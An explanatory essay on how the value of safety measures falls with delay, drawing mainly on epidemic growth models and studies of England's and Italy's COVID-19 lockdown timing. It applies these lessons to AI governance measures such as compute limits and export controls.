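# How AI safety measures lose value when they come late

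## What it means for a measure to lose value with delay

Some safety measures do less good the later they start. Epidemics are the best-measured case. Restrictions on contact that would halt an outbreak at a thousand infections may halt it at tens of thousands if they start a few weeks later. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have made similar claims about measures such as legal limits tied to the computing power used to train a model, export controls on AI chips, and temporary stops to development. Whether those claims hold depends on how the thing being controlled grows, which differs a good deal between measures.

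A measure's delay is the time between when it could first take effect and when it does. Delay here does not mean slowing AI development. A measure's window is the period during which it can still achieve its stated aim, so the same measure can have a shorter window for a more ambitious aim.

### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

A process compounds when its growth is proportional to its present size. Early in an epidemic, twice as many infected people cause twice as many new infections. If x₀ is the number of infections at the start and r is the growth rate, the number at time t is

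x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

Setting x(t) equal to 2x₀ gives the doubling time, ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. The starting number drops out.

If a measure stops the growth completely but starts late by a time d, it stops the process at a level e^(rd) times higher, whether the delay falls early or late in the growth. A delay of one doubling time doubles that level, and a delay of two quadruples it. A weaker measure, which only lowers the growth rate from r to some smaller r′, loses only a factor of e^((r−r′)d) from the same delay, because it would have prevented less growth during that time.

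Epidemiologists more often quote the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Above 1 the epidemic grows and below 1 it shrinks. R has no unit of time, so turning it into a growth rate takes one more quantity, the generation interval Tg: the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If every interval has the same length, the link is short to derive. Over a time Tg each infection leads to R new ones, and over the same time growth multiplies new infections by e^(r·Tg). Hence

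R = e^(r·Tg)

*How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) proves that the fixed-interval formula gives the highest R compatible with a given growth rate and average interval. Real intervals vary, and early transmission speeds up an epidemic more than late transmission slows it down, so a smaller R produces the same growth. In the simplest standard model, where infectious people recover at a constant rate, the relation is R = 1 + r·Tg. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, with a growth rate of 0.20 a day and an average interval of 2.85 days, the fixed-interval formula gives an R of 1.77 and the constant-recovery formula gives 1.57. The doubling time is about 3.5 days in both cases because it depends only on r.

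The growth rate, r, determines how much harm a delay does. Hepatitis C, another of Wallinga and Lipsitch's examples, has a generation interval of about 20 years and a growth rate of about 0.096 a year. Its R is between 2.9 and 6.8, well above that of influenza, yet infections take seven years to double. Acting a week later would have quadrupled infections in the 1918 influenza, but adds only about 0.2% for hepatitis C.

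Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and argue that modellers have relied too much on strength. To control an epidemic, a measure that cuts all transmission by the same proportion has to cut it by more than a factor of R, while one that finds and isolates infected people has to remove them at a rate higher than r.

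### One day and two days in China

Guo and Xiao (2020), in *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China*, estimated how short delays in control measures would have affected the first wave of COVID-19. They simulated individual infections, fitted the simulation to the official daily counts, and ran it again with the measures starting later. A delay of one day raised the cumulative number of confirmed cases on 15 March 2020 by 32.1%, and a delay of two days raised it by 73.4%. The two-day increase is close to the 74.5% expected if each day of delay multiplied the total by 1.321, and well above the 64.2% expected if each day added the same number of cases. The epidemic peaked only one or two days later, but the first day of delay added about 18,000 confirmed cases to a baseline of roughly 55,600.

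It is better established that infections compound than how fast they do. Guo and Xiao estimate that R was 4.97 at the start of the epidemic, about double the 2.2 and 2.46 that they cite from earlier work. With the same generation interval, a higher R means faster growth, so each day of delay does more harm. Guo and Xiao also concede that the official counts missed many mild and symptomless infections.

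Guo and Xiao's figure of 32.1% a day implies a doubling time of about two and a half days and a sevenfold rise over a week. In a second model of the same epidemic, reviewed in Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a week's delay tripled infections, which is equivalent to 17% a day. A third estimate, about 24% a day, falls in between. It comes from work by Yang and colleagues, cited in the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, in which measures five days later than the real ones led to 351,874 cases and measures five days earlier led to 40,991. All three estimates support the view that harm multiplies with delay, but anyone quoting a figure for one week's delay has to say which growth rate it assumes. The same caution applies to the estimates for England's first lockdown.

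### Four shapes of loss

Loss can also be steady rather than compounding. Some problems build up at a constant rate, as when a factory releases the same amount of a lasting pollutant every month. Each month of delay in fitting a filter then adds one month's pollution. The total can be large, but the tenth month of delay adds no more than the first.

A measure that prevents an irreversible step keeps its full value until the step is taken and has none afterwards. For example, a ban on publishing a model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it) protects equally well whether it takes effect a year or a day before publication, but it does nothing for that model once the weights are published.

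*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the development of catastrophically dangerous models, their release, and continued improvement in training methods. Improvement in training methods weakens controls gradually, so a loss can be permanent without being sudden. The paper rates other changes as reversible, including the growing influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international inspection.

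Barnett adds that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near. If there is a 5% chance of passing it in any given month, a measure that arrives after a year has only a 54% chance of arriving in time. For someone planning ahead, the measure's expected value therefore falls gradually with delay, even though its actual value would drop all at once when that point is passed.

In the remaining case, a measure keeps its value or gains value with delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei brings up the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 lawmakers did not know what form the dangers of AI would take, and that detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei heads, therefore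 supported disclosure laws first and now favours compulsory testing, with a government power to block a model's release. The argument was convenient for Anthropic, which stricter laws would have bound, but writing rules for unknown dangers is a real problem.

Politics can also favor waiting. In its work on the deadlock in global AI governance, the London policy institute Chatham House points to past crises that made policy changes possible. Waiting for a crisis may make a law easier to pass without making it more effective. A measure can also come too early. For example, a temporary lockdown that ends while most people are still susceptible may only postpone the wave of infections.

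One measure can combine several of these shapes. Amodei thinks detailed rules would have been premature in 2024, and also that the policy steps of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. Those views are compatible if, for a while, knowledge of the risks improved faster than the risks grew.

### Harm left over and harm averted

How much value a late measure has lost also depends on what one counts. Suppose one problem starts at 1 and doubles every month for ten months, ending at 1,024, and a second has the same start and end but grows by an equal amount each month. A measure stops the growth on the day the measure begins but cannot undo what has already happened.

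| Month in which the measure starts | Doubling problem: harm left | Doubling problem: share averted | Steady problem: harm left | Steady problem: share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 99.9% | 103 | 90% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 513 | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 75% | 819 | 20% |
| 9 | 512 | 50% | 922 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0% | 1,024 | 0% |

In the doubling problem, acting at once averts 1,023 units of harm compared with never acting. Acting at month 5 leaves 32 times as much harm as acting at once, but still averts 992 of those units, or 97% of the avoidable harm. Both figures are correct, so an advocate of haste can cite the 32-fold increase and an advocate of patience can cite the 97%.

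For nearly the whole period, a delayed measure averts a larger share of the avoidable harm from the doubling problem than from the steady one. Half of the doubling problem's growth falls in the last month, so a measure that arrives just before then still prevents half the avoidable harm, compared with a tenth for the steady problem. The share for the doubling problem then falls abruptly, from 50% at month 9 to zero at month 10.

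Calculating the share of harm averted also requires a forecast of where the growth would have ended. If the doubling would have continued for twenty months, acting at month 10 averts 99.9% of the avoidable harm, although the harm left is the same 1,024 that counted as total failure before. Comparing the harm left after two starting dates requires knowing only the growth between them. Guo and Xiao's percentages are comparisons of this kind.

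The window for acting therefore depends on how value is measured. It closes between months 6 and 7 if the aim is to keep the harm below 100, but stays open until month 9 if the aim is to avert at least half of the harm. The harm that remains is the better metric when there is a limit it must not exceed, such as the number of patients that hospitals can treat. The share of harm averted is useful for judging whether acting late is still better than giving up, which in this example it is until the very end.

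### Why writers on AI policy borrow the comparison

The comparison with a pandemic is attractive because both cases involve a fast process, slow institutions, and an early period in which the danger looks small. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, likened talk of an AI slowdown to the weeks in which politicians and journalists discounted the coming pandemic, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. A policy paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, warned that AI's growth could catch governments unprepared, as COVID-19 had. The essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* argues that a timely response to the virus meant acting before people agreed on the danger, and so risking seeming to overreact. These points concern how people respond to fast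 change, so they can be right even if the harm from AI does not multiply as infections do. In that case, however, an epidemic formula cannot give the loss from a month's delay.

To use the formula, one has to know what is growing. In an epidemic, the infections that multiply are themselves the harm, but the available figures for AI mostly describe inputs and abilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* estimates a 12- to 15-fold yearly gain in "effective capability", which is a doubling about every three months. Harm could rise much more slowly, or stay near zero and then jump when models cross some threshold of ability.

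The limits on growth matter as much. An epidemic slows as it uses up susceptible people. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* shows that, in the standard model, infections start to fall once the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/R₀, where R₀ is the reproduction number at the outset. No comparable figure exists for AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, notes that forecasters understand data centres and their costs, but not why models improve so regularly with more computing power, or whether they will stop. When nobody understands a process, he suggests assuming by default that its trend will last about as long again as it already has, rather than expecting it to level off early.

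Finally, the measure has to act on the growth itself. When China closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, infected travellers had already started outbreaks elsewhere. In the model used in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, the travel ban alone delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days. Guo and Xiao similarly found that locking down Hubei, the province around Wuhan, one day earlier would have cut cases in other provinces by 7.7%, and two days earlier by 11.6%. By comparison, delaying the nationwide measures by a single day would have increased cases by 32.1%. The Hubei lockdown reduced the number of infected people arriving in other provinces, but the outbreaks there were already growing without new arrivals. A limit on one input to AI, such as chips, could likewise fall short if better training methods keep progress going.

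## England's first COVID-19 lockdown: what one week cost

England's first lockdown took effect on 24 March 2020, a week after the government began advising people to keep apart. Several research teams have estimated that taking both steps a week earlier would have prevented between about half and about three quarters of first-wave deaths. All of these estimates model an epidemic that did not happen, and two statisticians have argued that the best-known model cannot support any such estimate.

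### March 2020

England's first COVID-19 death occurred on 5 March. A week later the government began asking people with a persistent cough or fever to isolate themselves. At that stage it aimed to slow the virus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that this approach might overwhelm the health service. On 16 March the government advised people to reduce social contact and asked affected households to quarantine. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March, and the prime minister announced the lockdown on 23 March, two weeks after Italy locked down.

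Officials also misjudged the speed of the epidemic. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, did not correct its estimate of the doubling time to three days until 23 March, according to its minutes. At that speed, infections grow fivefold in a week.

### How many deaths a week was worth

The best-known estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The team, mostly at Imperial College London, built a model that moves simulated people of different ages through the stages of infection and hospital care, and treats care homes separately. They fitted it to daily deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys of blood donors in each of England's seven health service regions. In the fitted model, the reproduction number R falls from 2.8 at the outset to 0.68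 in mid-April. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier and a week later, and counted deaths up to 1 July.

The same team had released a preprint, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), six months before the final paper. The two versions give different figures:

| Version | Lockdown | First-wave deaths | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
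|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | A week earlier | 15,700 | 8,900–26,800 | 5.7 days |
| Preprint | Actual date | 36,700 | | |
| Preprint | A week later | 102,600 | 66,400–154,800 | 4.7 days |
| Final | A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 | 7.6 days |
| Final | Actual date | 48,600 | | |
| Final | A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 | 4.8 days |

The last column is calculated as if the ratio between each figure and the one for the actual date were one week's growth. Between the two versions, the share of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented fell from 57% to 47%, but the number rose slightly, from 21,000 to 23,000.

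If the epidemic had been growing at a steady rate, moving the lockdown earlier or later would give the same doubling time. The final version's figures give 7.6 days for the earlier lockdown and 4.8 for the later one, and Knock and colleagues do not explicitly explain the difference. Some of it may be statistical uncertainty. With the 48,600 deaths held fixed, the interval for the earlier lockdown allows doubling times from 4 to 21 days, and the interval for the later one allows 4 to 8.

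Care homes may account for some of the rest. They contributed 28% of deaths, and Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising during the lockdown. If, as an extreme case, none of those deaths depended on the lockdown's date, the remaining deaths imply doubling times of 4.5 and 4.0 days, which are closer to each other and to direct measurements of the early epidemic. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, estimated from registered deaths that the UK epidemic initially doubled every 2.7 days, a growth rate of 0.254 a day.

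The effect of a further week's delay also varied by region. Deaths would have risen by 117% in London, where the epidemic had started about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire. Knock and colleagues attach very large uncertainty to these regional figures.

### Five weeks of lockdown for one week's delay

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a much simpler method that needs no assumptions about R or how long people stay infectious. The researchers took the daily count of cases confirmed in hospitals and public health laboratories and looked for the dates when its growth rate changed. Cases grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March, then by about 6% a day until 3–7 April, then shrank by about 4% a day. The researchers attributed the first change to the distancing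 advice and the second to the lockdown. They then simulated the epidemic with both changes one week earlier, and again with both two weeks earlier.

Locking down a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 1 June from 158,339 to 40,947, a 74% reduction. Locking down two weeks earlier would have cut them to 10,494. Each week of earlier action divided the total by about 3.9, as expected when infections compound.

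Arnold and colleagues estimated deaths by multiplying cases by a fixed ratio. They found that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 21,000 fewer hospital deaths, and about 34,000 fewer deaths in all settings. They trust the hospital figure more because earlier distancing would probably have helped care homes less. That may be one reason their 74% is so much higher than Knock and colleagues' 47%.

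Arnold and colleagues also estimated how long an earlier lockdown would have needed to last. By 1 June, after 69 days of lockdown, new confirmed cases had fallen to about 636 a day. If measures had started a week earlier, cases would have fallen to that level after 35 days. If they had started two weeks earlier, cases would never have exceeded it.

Cases growing at 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, and reversing that at a decline of 4% a day takes about 33 days. Starting a week late therefore increased the number of deaths. It also lengthens a lockdown by nearly five weeks if the government keeps restrictions in place until cases fall to a fixed level.

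Extending a lockdown is a poor substitute for starting it early. Knock and colleagues estimate that keeping England's lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by December (95% interval 1,100 to 14,100), while starting it one week earlier would have prevented 23,000 by July.

### Italy and the rest of Europe

Italy locked down on 9 March, earlier than England but with its epidemic further advanced. Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020), in *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*, fitted one growth trend to daily cases before the lockdown took effect and another afterwards, allowing two weeks for the effect to show. They then moved the change in trend a week earlier. In this model, cases up to 3 May were 60% lower and deaths 44% lower (95% interval 38 to 50%), or about 12,800 fewer deaths. The peak number of intensive care patients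 fell from 4,068 to 2,286. They think they underestimated the lives saved, because their model ignores the harm done when hospitals run out of ventilators.

Italy also offers evidence from observed differences between regions, rather than from simulations of what would have happened otherwise. The national lockdown began everywhere at once, but regions were at different stages of their epidemics. In *Effect of timing of implementation of containment measures on Covid-19 epidemic*, Timelli and Girardi (2021) counted the days between each region reaching about one case per 100,000 people and the start of lockdown. The gap was zero days in Calabria and 17 days in Lombardy. By 11 May, 0.05 people per 1,000 had died in Calabria, compared with 1.5 per 1,000 in Lombardy.

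Across all 21 regions the correlation between delay and mortality was 0.70, so delay accounts statistically for about half of the variation. Regions with similar delays could still have very different death rates. Veneto and Liguria locked down at nearly the same stage, after 15 and 14 days, but Liguria's death rate was more than twice Veneto's. Timelli and Girardi did not adjust for age, and the hardest-hit regions were mostly in the north, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between north and south.

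*The sooner, the better* (Demirgüç‐Kunt, Lokshin and Torre, 2021) found a similar pattern across countries in Europe and Central Asia. Those that locked down before their first death had an average peak of 0.79 daily deaths per million people, compared with 6.29 for those that waited until after a death. The medians were closer, at 0.85 and 2.81, so a few badly hit countries account for much of the difference in averages. Late lockdowns were also associated with larger falls in economic activity, which counts against the idea that waiting protected the economy.

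### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making on 20 November 2025 and summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Its main finding on timing was that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come sooner. She rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, concluding that by then they had left themselves no acceptable alternative.

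The figure of 23,000 is Knock and colleagues' estimate, and the Inquiry misdescribed it. Its summary presented the figure as the effect of bringing the compulsory lockdown forward to 16 March. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry after checking with Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's senior authors. According to the regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ferguson confirmed that the simulation had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The regulator also objected to the summary's claim that modelling had "established" the number.

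The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that this word was too definite. He said the finding on timing still stood, and that it rested on all the evidence Hallett had heard.

Arnold and colleagues' growth rates give a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from the lockdown alone. Cases fall by about three quarters if the changes in growth after the advice and after the lockdown both come a week earlier, and by roughly 40% if only the second does. The advice came while cases were growing by 21% a day, and the lockdown when growth had already slowed to 6%, so a week's delay in the advice did more damage, even though it was the weaker measure. This supports Hallett's view that earlier advice might have made the lockdown unnecessary, but it does not support attributing all 23,000 deaths to the timing of the lockdown order.

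### Voluntary caution

Critics of the Inquiry argue that people were already protecting themselves before the lockdown. The Spectator's Michael Simmons pointed to mobile phone data showing this, and to Sweden, where first-wave deaths followed a similar path to Britain's. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026, GB News) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

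Wood and Wit (2021) make the detailed technical case in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*. They rebuilt the model from the preliminary version of Knock and colleagues' study. In the original model, the rate of transmission can change direction only at twelve chosen dates, most of them dates of government measures. In March 2020 these were the 16th, the 23rd and the 25th, with none for the self-isolation advice or the closure of schools and pubs. Wood and Wit replaced this with a smooth curve whose shape depends much more on the data, and corrected two assumptions about how quickly illness develops. In their version, R was probably below 1 and infections were clearly falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under other lockdown dates.

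A separate reconstruction, *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, works backwards from deaths to dates of infection. It also shows fatal infections declining before the lockdown, and finds that the decline probably would not have reversed without one.

Arnold and colleagues' dates also support this. The slowdown they attribute to the lockdown appears in the test figures 10 to 14 days after it began, while the one they attribute to the distancing advice appears after only three to six days. If infections took equally long to show up in both cases, the first slowdown started between about 6 and 13 March. Testing was patchy at the time, so the dates are uncertain, but some of the caution probably came before the advice.

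A government can bring forward an order or an announcement, but not the fear people feel when they hear of deaths. With fewer deaths in early March, people might have been less careful, so acting earlier might have helped less than the models suggest. The estimate of 132,800 deaths for a later lockdown is probably also too high, because Knock and colleagues' model sets transmission by date, and simulated people do not become more careful as deaths rise.

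Timing may still have mattered. Wood and Wit say their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect, and they suggest that the other measures may have done more than Knock and colleagues allowed for. If so, introducing those measures earlier would still have saved lives, because all three growth estimates show infections multiplying quickly in early March.

UnHerd (2025) made a stronger claim against early action, citing an analysis of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. The second finding conflicts with the comparison by Demirgüç‐Kunt and colleagues. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence for either side because most of Europe imposed restrictions within a few weeks of Italy, so countries whose outbreaks began first almost inevitably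 acted later in their outbreaks. An average over many countries and dates also cannot show how much difference a week made where cases were doubling every three or four days.

### A larger second wave

People who avoided infection in spring because of an earlier lockdown would still have been susceptible in autumn. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, but add that earlier autumn restrictions could have prevented it. Their count of 23,000 lives stops on 1 July, so it excludes the second wave.

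spiked's *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) offers Czechia as the warning. It locked down on 16 March, with few cases, and infections peaked at 377 on 27 March. On 1 July people in Prague celebrated the end of the virus with a party on the Charles Bridge. The virus returned in October, and Czechia eventually recorded just over 43,000 COVID deaths, equivalent to about 258,000 in a country with the UK's population.

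Immunity from the first wave helped England in the autumn. Knock and colleagues estimate that R was 0.88 in the middle of the second lockdown, in November 2020, and would have been 1.05 without that immunity. After a smaller first wave, the November restrictions might therefore have been too weak to make infections fall. But only 8 to 22% of people, depending on the region, had been infected by December, too few to prevent a second wave anywhere in England.

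Even deaths that an earlier lockdown only postponed would have been worth postponing. As treatment improved and pressure on hospitals eased, the share of infected people who died fell from an estimated 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at its end, although the intervals overlap. By December there was a vaccine. How many of the 23,000 deaths would have been prevented rather than postponed depends mainly on what the government did in the autumn, and the Inquiry found that it acted late then too. Hallett thought a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November one or avoided it. Czechia's record is also evidence about the autumn as much as about March. Sustaining or repeating an early measure is a separate problem from introducing it in time.

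### Starting and stopping on noisy data

16 March was a less obvious date at the time than it looks in hindsight, because officials had only the reported cases, which were too few and too old to be a reliable guide. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, showed that such data are worse for deciding when to start controls than when to lift them.

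Suppose that surveillance picks up a fraction ρ of infections, each after a delay of τ days, and that a government acts when reported cases cross some fixed number. In an epidemic growing at a rate r, the reported count crosses that number later than true infections do, by

(1/r)·ln(1/ρ) + τ

The first term is the time the count needs to grow enough to make up for the missing cases. The second is the reporting delay, and the two add up. When infections are falling at a rate r, missing cases make the count drop below the number too soon, while the delay makes it drop too late. The error is then

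(1/r)·ln(1/ρ) − τ

If half of infections go unreported and the delay equals the doubling time, a government starts its lockdown two doubling times late. If infections later halve as quickly as they doubled, it ends the lockdown exactly on time.

In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi and Parag simulated COVID-19 with a more realistic 30% reporting rate and seven-day delay. With those figures and England's early growth of 21% a day, reported cases would cross the threshold 13 days late, when true infections were almost 13 times the threshold.

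But the two errors do not always cancel out when cases are falling. England's cases fell by only 4% a day, and at that rate the reported count would drop below the threshold about three weeks before infections did. A government relying on a fixed number of reported cases would then have lifted controls too early.

The asymmetry remains when R is estimated from the data, because recent infections are the least completely reported and make up most of the infections in a growing epidemic. In Parag and colleagues' simulations, case reports kept about a third as much of the available information about R during growth as during decline. Parag and colleagues also tested an algorithm that, every week, projects the harm from restrictions and the harm from infections and weighs one against the other. With COVID-19 settings, noisy data delayed the start of a lockdown by two to four weeks and its end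 by less than one week. With Ebola, which spreads more slowly, noisy data delayed the start by four to five weeks and the end by one to two.

The case for acting before the evidence is clear depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In Parag and colleagues' framework, a government should act once the probability that action is needed passes a threshold. If correct decisions do no harm, that threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed action. When missing a real epidemic is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act at a probability of 10%. If false alarms are more harmful, it should wait for strong evidence, even though that evidence will come late. Parag and colleagues conclude that weak early data may justify acting proactively while an epidemic grows, by accepting more false alarms or by paying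 for better warning signs. They model an evenly mixed population and a choice only between acting and waiting, so their results don't show how strict an early measure should be.

Acting early does not mean ignoring the data. Beregi and Parag's algorithm did better than a fixed lockdown schedule that ignored case numbers, unless reporting was extremely slow. Earlier decisions improved control and lowered the cost of restrictions. Even with perfect data, reviewing the policy every two weeks instead of every week led to higher peaks, much as a reporting delay did.

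## Short lockdowns: when acting too early fails

The estimates for England assume that the government could keep its lockdown in place for as long as needed. Some measures cannot last that long, because people stop complying or the economic damage becomes too great. If a lockdown has to end after a few weeks, starting it at the first sign of infection may only postpone the epidemic. Starting later can prevent more infections overall, even though many more people fall ill before the lockdown begins.

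### The susceptible–infected–recovered model

The standard model of an epidemic dates from 1927 and divides the population into three groups. S is the share of people who are susceptible, I the share who are infectious, and Z the share who have recovered and are immune. (Most texts write R for the recovered, but R already stands for the reproduction number here.) People move from S to I and from I to Z:

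dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dZ/dt = γI

β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible. Since only a share S of the population is, new infections arise at the rate βSI. γ is the recovery rate, which is 0.2 a day if people stay infectious for five days on average.

One infectious person therefore infects R₀ = β/γ others at the start and R₀·S later, so infections start to fall once S drops below 1/R₀, the herd immunity threshold. With an R₀ of 3, the epidemic reaches that threshold when two thirds of people have caught the disease. But 30% of the population is infectious at that moment and goes on infecting others, so 94% of people eventually catch the disease. Modellers call the extra 27 percentage points the overshoot.

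Britton and Leskelä (2022), in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, proved that in this model a temporary measure can reduce the overshoot but cannot bring total infections below the herd immunity threshold. Their proofs use a quantity they call the population's vulnerability:

V = S + I − ln(S)/R₀

If nobody intervenes, V stays at its starting value of about 1. Suppose a measure cuts transmission by a share u. People recover at the rate γI, so S + I falls at that rate, while the term −ln(S)/R₀ rises at the rate (1−u)γI. Adding the two gives

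dV/dt = −u·γI

A measure thus lowers V by u times the share of the population that recovers while it is in force. Once the epidemic is over, I is zero and the number of people who have escaped infection depends only on V. The lower V is, the more people have escaped. A short measure can therefore greatly reduce total infections only if many people are infectious while it lasts.

### How the epidemic rebounds

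Britton and Leskelä chose an R₀ of 3 and an average infectious period of five days to resemble the first wave of COVID-19. With these values, infections double every 1.7 days. If a government cuts transmission by 75% for 20 days, starting when 0.1% of people are infectious, the reproduction number falls to 0.75 and the infectious share shrinks to about 0.04% by the end of the lockdown.

But nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the reproduction number returns to almost 3 when the lockdown ends. Within two and a half days, 0.1% of people are infectious again. The epidemic then follows almost the same course as without the lockdown, but about 22 days later. Only about 0.25% of the population recovered during the lockdown, so V has hardly changed, and 94% of people still catch the disease. *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (2020) compares susceptible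 people to propellant. Almost all of it remains after a lockdown that comes too early, and most of it has already been used up when a lockdown comes too late.

In *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller describe how many schools closed after their first observed infection when the 2009 influenza pandemic spread beyond Mexico. Once the schools reopened and the virus returned, almost as many people were susceptible as before, so the outbreak was likely to be nearly as large as it would have been without the closures. The summer holidays seem to have done more, at least in the UK, where they split the epidemic into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced total infections.

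A measure that stays in place does not have this problem, so delaying it brings no benefit, though it may do little harm. *Quantifying optimal resource allocation strategies for controlling epidemics* (Maity, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) modelled measures that begin up to 19 days into an outbreak and then remain. With a weak package, a delay of up to 12 days left the peak almost unchanged, and a delay of 19 days, when the uncontrolled epidemic would have peaked, raised it by 17%. With a stronger package, the peak was noticeably higher after a seven-day delay and 74% higher after 19 days. Neither package was strong enough to stop the initial growth, so infections kept rising towards a peak even when the measures started early. A lockdown that makes infections fall, like England's, loses value from the first day of delay.

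### Three aims, three starting dates

Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller asked when a government should start a measure that it can use only once, with fixed strength and length. In their main example, R₀ is 2.5, and the measure prevents four out of five transmissions for twice the average infectious period. The best starting date depends on the government's aim.

If the goal is to delay infections until a treatment is available, the government should start the lockdown at once. This postpones the average infection the most, although the peak and total number of infections stay almost the same.

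To lower the peak of infections, a short lockdown should start partway through the growth phase. Infections then peak once as the lockdown begins and again after it ends. Starting later raises the first peak but lowers the second, and the best start date makes the two peaks equal.

To lower the total number of infections, a short lockdown should start just before infections would have peaked on their own. In the example, that is when about 60% of people have caught the disease. Di Lauro and colleagues think this explains why some cities that introduced restrictions later in the 1918 influenza pandemic had fewer deaths. The explanation fits the model, but cities also differed in other ways that could have affected their death rates.

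The vulnerability equation shows how much a short measure can lower the peak. Infections peak when S equals 1/R₀, and at that point I equals V minus a constant, so any reduction in V lowers a later peak by the same amount. Suppose infections would peak at P without control, and the government stops all transmission from when a share i of people is infectious until nearly all of them have recovered. V falls by i, so the later peak is P − i. The overall peak is the higher of i and P − i, which is smallest when both equal P/2. Even a complete stop to transmission can therefore at most halve the peak, unless it lasts until there is a vaccine.

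For total infections, Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, derived an approximate rule for short measures. The government should start when the susceptible share has fallen to

S ≈ 1/R₀ + ξ·Δt·(R₀ − 1 − ln R₀)/(2R₀)

where ξ is the share of transmission that continues during the measure and Δt is its length in average infectious periods. For a very brief measure the second term vanishes, so the best moment is the herd immunity threshold itself. Longer measures should start earlier.

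How much the aims conflict depends on the disease and the measure. *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat, 2026) examines a mild case, with an R₀ of 1.8 and a 30% cut in transmission lasting four infectious periods. The total number of infections is lowest if the measure starts when 70% of people are still susceptible, close to the 72% given by Atias and Assaf's formula. The peak is lowest if it starts at 88%. Starting at 88% instead of 70% nearly halves the peak, from about 10.5%, and raises the total only from 63% to 66% of the population. Rozán and colleagues suggest that it may be better to aim for a low peak here.

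With stronger measures the choice is harder. Britton and Leskelä compared two strategies that involve the same total amount of restriction, counted as strength multiplied by days:

| Strategy | Start | Length | People ever infected | Highest share infectious at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | | | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 75% lockdown, timed for the lowest total | Day 23.6 | 20 days | 75.8% | 28.9% |
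| Adjustable restrictions, designed for a low peak | Day 17.0 | 36.6 days | 84.3% | 7.5% |

The lockdown timed to minimise total infections barely lowers the peak. Britton and Leskelä argue that minimising infections also minimises deaths, but they assume that a fixed proportion of infected people die. If hospitals are overwhelmed, that proportion rises, and a lockdown that lowers the peak further could cause fewer deaths despite more infections.

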